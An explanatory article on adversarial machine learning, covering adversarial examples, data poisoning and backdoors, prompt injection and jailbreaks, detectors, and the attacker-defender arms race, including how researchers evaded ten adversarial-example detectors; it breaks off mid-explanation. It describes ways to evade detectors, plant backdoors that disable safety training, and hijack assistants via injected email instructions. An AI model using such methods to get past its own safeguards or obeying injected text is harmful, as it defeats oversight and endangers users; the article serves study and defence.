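# The arms race between adversarial attacks and their detection, and how attacks should be measured against defences

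## What are adversarial attacks, detectors and mitigations?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of the defences against them. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. This gives attackers two extra targets, the data the system learns from and the data it later judges. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field's first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a filter and still leave the message readable. Spammers used similar tricks, misspelling words that filters associate with spam and adding words typical of legitimate mail. Filter designers responded, spammers moved their text into attached images, and both sides have continued to adapt since.

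### Classifiers, losses and gradients

Most of the early research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this by passing the pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic, governed by adjustable numbers called parameters, to compute a score for every label. It then returns the label with the highest score.

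Developers train the network on examples whose correct labels are known. For each example they compute a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss shows whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. In each of many small steps, developers adjust all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

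The same calculation works on the input. If the parameters stay fixed, the gradient can show for each pixel whether making it slightly brighter would raise the loss. Someone who wants the network to be wrong can use this to decide how to change the picture.

### Altered inputs

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a very cheap way to make one, the fast gradient sign method:

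$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the parameters and J the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient at each pixel, so every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever direction raises the loss. This attack is untargeted because any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and moves the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss for t. The standard illustration, reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after a change too small to notice. In that example ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

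Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a small change matters because its effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a model multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values by a weight of size 0.01, positive or negative, and adds up the results. Shifting one pixel by 0.007 moves the sum by 0.00007. Shifting every pixel by 0.007, each in the direction of its own weight's sign, moves the sum by 7. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move it by about 0.02. Neural networks are not linear in this way, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close enough, because designers favour near-linear components that are easy to train. One alternative explanation is that networks rely on image features that do not match human perception.

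*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was designed to be fast and does not find the smallest change that works. Taking several smaller steps and recalculating the gradient each time gives better results. A larger ε fools the model more often but makes the change easier for a person to see, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes.

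Attackers outside the laboratory often don't use gradients. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring the image.

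### How close is close?

To say that an altered image is "close" to the original, researchers need a distance. Most use one of the Lp distances. Write v for the list of pixel changes, the altered image minus the original; then

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_i |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Three choices of p are the most common. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L∞, the limit as p grows, is the largest change to any single pixel, and L0 is by convention the number of pixels changed. The three can give very different values for the same change. In a 28 by 28 pixel image with brightness between 0 and 1, changing every pixel by 0.25 gives an L∞ distance of 0.25, an L2 distance of 7 and an L0 distance of 784. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 under all three. A claim that an attack stays "within distance 0.25" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies which distance. The fast gradient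 sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, so it makes sense only under L∞.

All three only approximate what a person would notice. They also work poorly for data other than images and sound. Text is made of discrete words, which can't be adjusted by 1% the way a pixel's brightness can, and changing one word may reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker adds harmful examples to the data used to train the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on a spam filter, in which the attackers got it to train on spam messages stuffed with long runs of words that are common in legitimate mail. The filter came to associate those words with spam and began to block genuine messages. That attack degraded the whole system, but other poisoning attacks affect only a few chosen inputs, which makes them far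 harder to detect from overall accuracy.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries the attacker's trigger, such as a small square of white pixels in the corner of a picture. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data. The attacker picks a target label, adds the trigger to a small portion of the training images and, in the simplest version, changes their labels to the target. The developer then trains the network on the mixture as usual. The loss is lowest when the network classifies the clean images correctly and also gives the target label to any image with the trigger, so training installs both behaviours. In a "clean-label" attack the attacker leaves the labels unchanged, which looks less suspicious but typically takes more poisoned examples.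 An attacker who controls the training process, or who can edit the parameters directly, may skip poisoning the data and hand over a backdoored model.

A backdoor attacker usually has to act twice, once to plant the behaviour and again to present the trigger. A defender can therefore look for signs of the attack in the training data, the finished model and later inputs.

### Language models

Language models share all of these weaknesses. An attacker can poison their training text, for example so that a particular phrase switches off their safety training. They also have a weakness that image classifiers, which receive only an image, don't have, because they receive their instructions and the material they should work on as one stream of text.

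Prompt injection exploits this. The attacker places text in material that the model will read, to make the model follow the attacker instead of the user. For example, an attacker might email someone instructions to forward private messages to an outside address. If the recipient's assistant reads the inbox and can send mail, it may comply. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker rather than the victim, and writes a prompt to get the model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. One approach is to write the request in a language that the safety training hardly covered but that the model still understands. Usage varies, and Vassilev and colleagues also count some instructions typed by the user as prompt injection.

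### Detectors

A detector gives each item it examines a suspicion score and flags the item if the score passes a threshold. Detectors differ in what they examine, and the score can be based on almost any measurable property that tends to differ between attacks and harmless items.

Some detectors examine inputs as they arrive. A common design is a second neural network, trained on natural and altered images, that outputs a score. For a language model, the score may be perplexity, which measures how improbable a piece of text is, since some automatically generated attack strings look like gibberish.

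Others examine training data before or during training. One early procedure adds a candidate example to the training set and rejects it if the resulting model is less accurate. Later procedures search the network's internal representations of its training examples for a cluster that is separate from the rest.

A model detector checks a finished network for a backdoor. Neural Cleanse is an influential example. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that would make the network give that label to nearly any image. In a clean network, these patterns should be similar in size. If one label needs a far smaller pattern than the others, the search has probably found a trigger. The method needs some clean data and works best when the trigger is a fixed patch.

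Mistakes have different consequences in the three settings. A false alarm about an input annoys one user, and one about a training example loses a little data. A false alarm about a model may lead developers to discard a model that was expensive to train.

### Mitigations

A mitigation removes or weakens an attack's effect. Xu and colleagues divide backdoor repairs into pruning, which deletes the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further, often on a small clean dataset, until the hidden behaviour fades. A well-known pruning method removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, because they may respond to the trigger instead, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. Neither approach requires knowing the trigger.

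The main mitigation for altered inputs is adversarial training. Developers generate adversarial examples during training and add them to the data with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with an ε of 0.25. An ordinary network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, while an adversarially trained network misread 17.9%. These 2014 results are for a one-step attack, and the adversarially trained network was still highly confident on the digits it got wrong.

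Repairs can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Pruning a neuron that looks idle may remove one that handles rare but legitimate cases, and a model trained to ignore small changes may ignore some that matter. Vassilev and colleagues report that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data and requires more computation. On MNIST, however, Goodfellow and colleagues found that it slightly reduced the error on unaltered digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

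### Measuring attacks and detectors

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the effect the attacker wants. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack or a backdoor succeeds only if the model outputs the label the attacker chose. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the model gets right. A backdoor attacker wants both to be high, because people are unlikely to use a model that performs badly on ordinary inputs. A defender wants a mitigation to keep clean accuracy high and leave a low residual success rate, which is the attack success rate after the mitigation is applied.

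Detectors need two further numbers. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, supply a sobering pair. They tested detectors trained to recognise altered images on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and found that catching 70% of the attacks meant wrongly flagging 40% of the natural images. The designers of those detectors had not claimed that they would work on such pictures. With 1,000 images of each kind, the rates come out like this:

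| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **1,000 altered images** | 700 (true positives) | 300 (false negatives) |
| **1,000 natural images** | 400 (false positives) | 600 (true negatives) |

Attacks rarely make up half of real traffic, which makes the detector's flags even less reliable. If 100 of every 10,000 inputs are attacks, the same detector flags 70 of them along with 3,960 harmless inputs, so fewer than 2 in 100 flagged inputs are attacks.

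Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the table above gives one point on such a curve. A detector that guesses at random has a curve along the diagonal. The area under the curve summarises performance as one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. But this number averages over thresholds that nobody would use, so a detector with a respectable area can still miss most attacks at the low false positive rates a busy service can tolerate.

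The evasive success rate counts the attempts that both succeed and go undetected, which none of these other rates does alone.

### What the attacker knows

Every one of these numbers depends on who is attacking. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For detectors, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- A **zero-knowledge** attacker does not know that a detector exists, and attacks the classifier as if it were undefended.
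- A **limited-knowledge** attacker knows what type of detector is in place and how its developers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.
- A **perfect-knowledge** attacker has everything, including the detector's parameters.

In the middle case, the attacker can train a substitute detector, find adversarial examples that defeat it, and try them on the real one. This can work because attacks often transfer, meaning that an example made for one network also fools another that learned the same task separately. In the MNIST experiment, altered digits made for the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary network 40.9% of the time, and those made for the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time.

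Researchers use the term "zero-knowledge" in different ways. Many sort attackers into white-box, grey-box and black-box by how much they know about the whole system, and Biggio and Roli use "zero-knowledge" for the black-box case, where the attacker can do little more than send queries and read the answers. Carlini and Wagner use it for an attacker who knows nothing about the detector but may know every parameter of the classifier.

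An attack is static if its designer fixed it in advance, without regard to the defence under test, and adaptive if the designer built or optimised it against that defence. A zero-knowledge attack on a detector is static by definition. A fully informed attacker could also run a static attack, to save effort or for comparison, so knowledge of the defence does not by itself make an attack adaptive.

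An attacker usually adapts to a detector that works on images by adding the detector's score to the loss that the gradient steps minimise. Each step then moves the image towards both the wrong label and a lower suspicion score. Carlini and Wagner found that the result depends heavily on how the attacker combines these two aims. With the most obvious combination, the search often failed, which made the defence look considerably stronger than it was.

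## Why do attackers and defenders keep adapting?

Spammers began hiding their text in attached images in 2005. According to Biggio and Roli, so much image spam arrived in 2006 and 2007 that filter designers quickly built software to extract text from images and a list of fingerprints of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images to confuse the software, which made them look much like the CAPTCHAs that websites use to keep spam bots out. Designers next trained classifiers on low-level visual properties of the images. Image spam had declined by 2017, but spammers had moved on to other tricks.

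### Reacting and anticipating

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) describes a reactive arms race between attackers and classifier designers. The attacker studies the defence and devises an attack that gets past it. The designer then studies the new attack and, if it matters enough, updates the classifier, typically by retraining it on the new samples or by adding features that reveal them. (A feature is a measured property of an item, such as whether an email contains a certain word.) The attacker studies the updated classifier, and the cycle repeats. The designer learns of each attack only after someone has used it, so a purely reactive defence has no countermeasure for a new attack.

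They propose that the designer instead play both attacker and defender before deployment. The designer writes down a threat model, works out the best attack under that model, and measures how much damage it does. If the damage is serious, the designer adds a countermeasure and repeats the process.

Biggio and colleagues claim only that this proactive version delays each step of the reactive race, because the real attacker needs more time, skill and resources to find a weakness that the designer missed. The system should therefore stay secure for longer and need less frequent attention. The benefit depends on whether the designer anticipated the right attack.

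### Training on the past

Ordinary testing can't replace this exercise. Developers usually train the classifier on part of their data and count its mistakes on the rest. The result predicts future performance only if future items resemble the data already collected, and a spam filter's won't, because the spammer chooses what to send next.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that methods for data that drift over time don't solve the problem either. They treat changes, such as a gradual shift in the vocabulary of email, as independent of the classifier, but spam changes because of the classifier. Once a filter penalises the word "free", for example, spammers have a reason to stop using it.

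A later paper with the same title, *Adversarial classification* (2018), gives an example from payment fraud. Fraudsters who find that one huge transaction is likely to trigger an alarm start making smaller ones more often. A detector trained on the old cases associates fraud with large transactions. By catching those, it leads fraudsters to change their behaviour, which makes its training data out of date.

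### A game with no fixed solution

A simple game with invented numbers shows why the switching doesn't stop when one side finds a good choice. Suppose an attacker has two attacks, A and B, and a defender has two detectors, one designed for each attack. Each attack succeeds 10% of the time against the detector designed for it and 90% of the time against the other.

| Attack success rate | Attack A | Attack B |
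|---|---|---|
| **Detector for A** | 10% | 90% |
| **Detector for B** | 90% | 10% |

Suppose the attacker starts with attack A and the defender with the detector for A. The attack succeeds one time in ten, so the attacker switches to attack B, which succeeds nine times in ten against that detector. The defender then switches to the detector for B, the attacker returns to A, and the defender returns to the detector for A. After these four switches, both are back where they began. In every cell of the table, one side can gain 80 percentage points by switching. A pair of strategies where neither side can do better by switching alone is called a Nash equilibrium, and this game has none in which both sides make a fixed choice.

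The defender could choose at random instead. If the defender runs the detector for A with probability q, the two attacks succeed at these rates:

$$\text{A: } 0.1q + 0.9(1-q) = 0.9 - 0.8q \qquad \text{B: } 0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q$$

The attacker picks the attack with the higher success rate. At q = 0.7, that is attack B, which succeeds 66% of the time. Both attacks succeed half the time at q = 0.5, but at any other value of q, one of them succeeds more often than that. Likewise, if the attacker favours one attack, the defender can gain by favouring the matching detector. If both sides mix evenly, neither can gain by changing, so the game has an equilibrium, but half of all attacks still succeed there.

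The 50% success rate assumes that neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. In practice, a defender often has to commit first. A developer installs a detector and leaves it running, so attackers can study it. An attacker who knows which detector is running picks the attack it is worse at catching and succeeds 90% of the time, whichever detector the defender chose. If the defender could see the attack first, the attacker would succeed 10% of the time. Seeing the opponent's choice therefore shifts the success rate by 40 percentage points in favour of the side that sees it.

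A defender who must commit first can still hide part of the choice. Suppose the system randomly picks one of the two detectors for each incoming file, and the attacker knows q but not which detector was picked. The attacker's best success rate is then 0.5 + 0.8 × |q − 0.5|, which is lowest, at 50%, when both detectors are equally likely to be picked. The system has to pick again for each file, because a defender who picks at random once and runs that detector for a year gives the attacker a fixed target.

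Running both detectors on every input and blocking whatever either one flags would hold both attacks in this game to 10% or less, but with the false alarms from both detectors. This works as long as the attacker has only A and B. A third attack that neither detector recognises would get back to 90%, and real attackers can look for one.

### A spam filter that expects the spammer

Dalvi and colleagues gave this kind of contest its first formal treatment. In their model, Dalvi and colleagues give each side its own gains and costs. The classifier's owner gains from correct decisions, loses from wrong ones and may have to pay to measure a feature. The adversary gains when a malicious item gets through and pays for every change made to disguise it. For a spam message x that the filter would catch, let x* be the cheapest altered version that the filter would pass. The adversary's best strategy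 A is then

$$A(x) = \begin{cases} x^* & \text{if } W(x, x^*) < \Delta U \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where W is the cost of the changes and ΔU is the gain from getting the message through. If the cheapest disguise costs more than it earns, the spammer doesn't bother with it.

The experiments used a naive Bayes filter, which was then the standard method for detecting spam. It gives each word a weight based on how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. A spammer can evade the filter by adding enough words that are more common in legitimate mail to bring the total below the threshold.

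Their improved filter takes this into account. For every message x′ that arrives, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that a spammer would have turned into x′:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

This rule can treat a message that only just passes the ordinary filter as suspicious, because an attacker who disguises a message as little as possible stops changing it once it passes.

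They tested both filters on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 of them legitimate and 481 spam. The simulated spammer gained 20 points for each spam message that got through and lost one point for each added word. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. Against the same attack, the improved filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

In another version, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. The ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the improved filter missed 164. Adding words was therefore more effective than using synonyms against the ordinary filter but less effective against the improved one, so ranking the two attacks by their success against the ordinary filter would give the wrong order for the improved filter.

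These results rest on assumptions that favour the defender. The improved filter was designed with knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy, while the spammer didn't know that the filter had changed. Dalvi and colleagues therefore also let the game continue for many rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the real filter's latest decisions and attacked that model. The improved filter did better than the ordinary one in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels. This happened because innocent words that the spammer had used heavily no longer counted as signs of legitimate mail in the next model, so the spammer dropped them. After a round without them in spam, they looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them.

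Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists in a special case, where each change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible. Computing the equilibrium requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither a spammer nor a filter designer has.

### PDFrate and its attackers

The contest over PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files, has left a longer record. A malicious PDF exploits a flaw in the program that opens it to run the attacker's code. *Announcing PDFrate Public Service* (2012), by the detector's author, dates the start of work on PDFrate to 2009, when attackers pursuing specific targets had an almost unbroken supply of newly discovered PDF flaws.

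*Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2012) describes PDFrate, which measures 202 features of a file, such as the number of fonts and the length of the author's name, without running anything inside it. PDFrate then scores the file with a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees trained on different random samples of the data. The score is the share of trees that classify the file as malicious. Smutz and Stavrou trained the system on 10,000 files and tested it on 100,000 from a university network. It detected over 99% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged at most 0.2% of the harmless ones.

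They had also simulated an attacker who knew the most important features and gave them values typical of harmless files, which badly reduced the detector's accuracy. When they altered some of the malicious training examples in the same way and retrained the detector, its accuracy recovered. They concluded that it would resist mimicry even by an attacker who knew the features, the method and the training data.

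Šrndić and Laskov's *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* tested the live PDFrate service. The attack exploited the fact that an ordinary PDF reader follows an index to the parts of the file it needs, while PDFrate scanned all the raw bytes. Adding content that the index did not point to therefore changed PDFrate's measurements without changing what the file did when opened. Šrndić and Laskov could set 35 features freely and increase another 33, together about a third of all the features.

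The first attack, mimicry, copied the feature values of a harmless file as closely as possible. The second trained a substitute classifier and followed its gradient towards a lower score, while staying close to the values found in real harmless files. Both attacks started from 100 malicious files that were already in PDFrate's training data, 97 of which scored 100%. After the attacks, the median score was between 28% and 42%, depending on the method and on what the attacker knew. Knowledge of the features mattered most. An attacker who knew only some of them could bring the median down to about 33%, and also knowing the training data and the type of classifier lowered it only to about 28%. A separate malware-analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

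Šrndić and Laskov then rebuilt the countermeasure of Smutz and Stavrou. A detector trained on the simulated attack resisted it, but its accuracy fell below 10% against the new mimicry attack. Training on the new attack restored its accuracy. This is close to the two-by-two game, except that the numbers here were measured rather than invented.

The simulated attack was the wrong one to prepare for in any case. Smutz and Stavrou had changed numbers in a table of features, not actual files. The features of a real PDF depend on one another. Changing one field alters the file's size, which shifts the relative position of other elements. When Šrndić and Laskov carried out the same attack on real files, it had little effect.

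In *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) trace two lines of escalation from the original detector. In the first, PDFrate's designers responded to the mimicry and gradient attacks by using a more varied set of classifiers and adding a third verdict, "uncertain". A file passes if at most a quarter of the classifiers vote "malicious", is called malicious if at least three quarters do, and is "uncertain" otherwise. An attack that lowers a file's score from 100% to 30% therefore no longer gets it declared harmless.

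The next attack in this line was reverse mimicry. *Digital Investigation of PDF Files* (2017) explains that a reverse-mimicry attacker adds malicious content to a harmless file, instead of adding harmless content to a malicious one as in ordinary mimicry. The file therefore starts out with the measurements of a genuine document. Defenders responded by examining what the JavaScript code in a file would do. Their detector flags a file if the code calls a vulnerable function, or if its behaviour is unknown or looks potentially malicious. Li and colleagues rate it among the best PDF detectors of its time but note that it still raises many false alarms.

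The actual history was less orderly than this sequence. Šrndić and Laskov already cite a small experiment in which reverse mimicry worked against the original PDFrate, and Li and colleagues list reverse mimicry among the attacks that the three-verdict version was meant to resist.

The second line began with a genetic algorithm. It makes many variants of a malicious file, discards those that no longer work, keeps those with the best scores from the detector and repeats the process. The attacker needs only these scores, not knowledge of the features or the training data. PDFrate returned an exact percentage for every file. Šrndić and Laskov had criticised this for giving users more information than they need and helping attackers. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), the genetic attack was very effective against PDFrate and Hidost, another PDF detector.

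One response was to lower the threshold for flagging a file and to limit the number of queries. The researchers who proposed this also showed how to get around restrictions on the detector's responses, using a search that needs only a yes or no. The search makes a series of changes to a file and compares how many changes it takes to get the file past the detector with how many it takes to break the file.

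Another response was to change the features. The defence in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) relies on features that an attacker cannot remove without breaking the malicious function. For their tests, its designers also strengthened the mimicry attack by imitating the 30 files that the target detector rated most harmless, rather than 30 random harmless ones. They used a sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious files, to check that the resulting files still worked. Li and colleagues end their second line with this defence and count it among the best of its time.

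Researchers developed most of these attacks and defences, sometimes both in the same paper. This history is therefore good evidence of how a detector can fail once someone studies it, but weak evidence of what criminals do.

### What each move costs

Attackers and defenders also face different constraints. A defender has to limit false alarms. In the spam experiments, Dalvi and colleagues penalised blocking a legitimate message 10, 100 or 1,000 times as heavily as letting spam through. Without any attack, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages at the lowest penalty and 165 at the highest. An email provider that takes more care not to block legitimate mail therefore has to let more spam through.

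Updating a detector costs money too. Someone has to notice the new attack, collect examples and label them before retraining the detector. Dalvi and colleagues wrote that in 2004 people repeatedly rebuilt detectors by hand, and expected that people would always have to intervene regularly.

It takes effort to disguise an attack without breaking it. A malicious PDF must still run its code, and a spam message must still sell something. But attackers can reuse each other's inventions. Biggio and Roli give the example of phishing kits, which automatically break into vulnerable websites and hide phishing pages there, so that people with little skill can use techniques that someone else developed. An underground market makes it easy to profit from such attacks.

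These differences affect how much a proactive defence can achieve. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, an attacker gives up on a disguise when it costs more than the attack would earn. A spammer earns very little from each message, so a modest increase in cost may be enough. PDFrate was originally meant to counter groups that send malicious documents to chosen targets. A single successful infection may justify months of work for these groups, so the same increase in cost may only slow them down.

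## Can a detector survive an attack optimised against its score?

The attackers of PDFrate could change only about a third of its features, and they had to keep each file working. Attackers have more freedom with an image because they can change every pixel. If the detector is a neural network, its gradient shows how to change each pixel to lower the suspicion score. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested how much this helps an attacker on ten detectors from the first seven papers that had proposed detecting altered images, and they evaded all ten.

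### Ten detectors, three attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, first against an attacker who was unaware of the detector and then against one who knew everything about it. An attacker with limited knowledge was worth simulating only if the unaware attacker had failed and the informed one had succeeded, since otherwise the result for that attacker was already clear.

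All their attacks build on one search, which looks for the smallest change that makes a network output a chosen label t:

$$\text{minimise } \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x') \quad\text{where}\quad \ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for label i, the raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The loss ℓ measures how far the target label trails the highest-scoring other label. It stops falling once the target leads by κ, and from then on the search only minimises the change to the image. With κ = 0 the network barely picks the target, while with a larger κ it misclassifies the image with high confidence. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary. The attack finds a suitable value by trial and error.

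This search is much stronger than the quick methods that most of the detectors' designers had used in their own tests. Metzen and colleagues, for instance, had attached a detector network to the inner layers of a classifier, and it caught 99% of the images made with simple attacks. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the images made with the stronger search, with 28% false alarms, even though the search wasn't designed to evade the detector.

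In a simpler defence, Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier an extra label, "adversarial", and retrained it to assign that label to altered images. On MNIST this caught 98.5% of the attacks by an attacker unaware of the defence. An attacker who knows about it runs the same search on the retrained network. The search already requires the target label to beat every other label, which now includes "adversarial". This attack succeeded every time, and the mean L2 distortion (the average distance between the original and the altered image) rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. For comparison, turning four pixels from black to white gives a distance of 2, and turning five gives 2.24.

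Gong and colleagues kept the detector as a separate network, so the attacker has two sets of outputs to deal with. Carlini and Wagner merged them into one imaginary classifier G with one label more than the original. For the ordinary labels, G uses the classifier's logits unchanged. The extra label means "attack", and its score is

$$G_{\text{attack}}(x) = \left(1 + Z_D(x)\right) \times \text{the classifier's highest logit for } x$$

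Z_D is the detector's output, which is positive when the detector classifies the image as an attack. Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 8. If the detector outputs 0.5, the extra label scores 1.5 × 8 = 12, so G chooses it. If the detector outputs −0.5, the extra label scores 0.5 × 8 = 4, so G keeps the classifier's choice. Any image that G assigns to the target label has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector. The search on G succeeded every time, at a mean distortion of 2.31.

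The results for all ten were as follows. Distortions are mean L2 distances, and the two datasets aren't comparable with each other.

| What the detector uses | Unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label | Catches 98.5% (MNIST) | 100% success, distortion 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | 98% accuracy (MNIST) | 100% success, distortion 2.05 → 2.31 |
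| Detector network on inner layers | Catches 81% with 28% false alarms (CIFAR-10) | Evasion at distortion 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Principal components of the pixels | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evasion by leaving the later components alone |
| Classifier limited to a few components | Not reported | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage catches 62% with 37% false alarms (MNIST) | Not needed |
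| Statistical test on sets of images | Finds no difference | Not needed |
| Density of last-layer features | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Distortion 2.05 → 3.81 (MNIST) |
| Disagreement under random dropout | Catches 75% (MNIST), 95% (CIFAR-10) | 98% success, distortion 2.05 → 3.68 (MNIST) |
| Blurring the image first | Undoes 80% of low-confidence attacks | No increase in distortion |

Some of these detectors relied on quirks of the data. Principal component analysis rewrites each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Altered MNIST digits used the last patterns far more than natural digits did, which seemed to be a sign of an attack. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the image, which is black in natural MNIST digits but had faint marks after the attacks. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border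 unchanged, and the difference disappeared in CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border.

The density detector, which flags an image whose internal features lie far from those of training images with the same label, had a similar problem. On CIFAR-10, it scored the altered image as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

### Why the choice of loss decides the result

Carlini and Wagner built G from logits and kept it nearly linear because one constant c has to work throughout the search. Adding the detector's probability of "attack" to the loss would be simpler, but probabilities change very unevenly. Suppose a network has two labels and the target trails by 10 logits. The target's probability is about 0.00005, and raising its logit slightly raises that probability by only 0.00005 times as much. When the two labels are level, the same small rise has about 5,500 times the effect.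 A value of c that suits the end of the search therefore does almost nothing at the start. The difference between the logits changes at the same rate throughout.

The dropout detector runs the network 30 times, switching off a random selection of neurons each time, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. Its designers hoped that natural images would get the same answer every time and altered ones would not. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it by putting a measure of how much the answers disagree into G, in place of the detector's output. No value of c worked because the measure uses probabilities, and the detector still caught 60% of the images.

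They then left the detector's score out of the loss altogether. They drew several copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of neurons switched off, and minimised the sum of their ordinary losses:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

If every copy gives the target label, the answers don't vary and the detector has nothing to flag. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The attacker knew the same things in both cases, so an evaluator who stopped after the first attempt would have reported a fairly good detector.

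The attack on the density detector split the search into two phases. The first found an image that fooled the classifier, though the detector usually flagged it. The second changed that image until its features were more typical than those of half the training images. Each phase could then have its own value of c.

### The detectors that raised the cost

The density and dropout detectors forced attacks to distort images more. On MNIST, both nearly doubled the distortion, to the level where people begin to notice something wrong with the digit. The dropout detector raised the distortion on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained invisible.

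Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten they had not completely broken. They reasoned that the attacker can't know which neurons will be off, and so needs an image that works on many versions of the network at once. That is nearly as hard as fooling a network whose parameters are secret. They thought randomness was the most promising direction for future work.

Secrecy alone gave the other detectors little protection. To simulate an attacker who knows the method but not the parameters, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half and trained one copy of the Grosse defence on each half. Images made to attack the first copy also fooled the second 98% of the time, at a mean distortion of 5.3. The success rate was also 98% between two undefended networks, at a distortion of 5.1. Not knowing the parameters forced the attacker to distort the images a good deal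 more, but adding the detector increased the distortion by only another 4%.

The same approach worked on the other detectors. Images made to fool a substitute for the inner-layer detector also fooled the real one 84% of the time, or 98% with 28% more distortion. For the density detector, an attacker with only 5% of the training data did as well as one with all of it. Images that evaded one dropout network evaded another 90% of the time, or 98% with 15% more distortion.

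### Two goals that pull against each other

Carlini and Wagner had to design a new loss for almost every detector. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, looked for a method that needs less tuning. They start from projected gradient descent, the standard attack by then. It fixes the largest permitted change in advance, takes many small gradient steps, and after each step moves the image back within the limit if necessary. With a detector in place, the usual approach was to minimise a weighted sum,

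$$\mathcal{L}(x') + \lambda\, g(x')$$

where 𝓛 is low when the classifier gives the target label and g is the detector's score. The weight λ decides how much each goal matters.

Fooling the classifier and the detector together is hard because the change that fools the classifier often raises the detector's suspicion score. In a two-pixel image, let a = (1, 0) be the direction that lowers the classifier's loss fastest, and let b = (−0.6, 0.8) be the direction that lowers the detector's score fastest. Both vectors have length 1, and for simplicity we assume that a unit step along a lowers the loss by 1 and a unit step along b lowers the score by 1. The step along a then raises the detector's score by 0.6, because a · b = −0.6.

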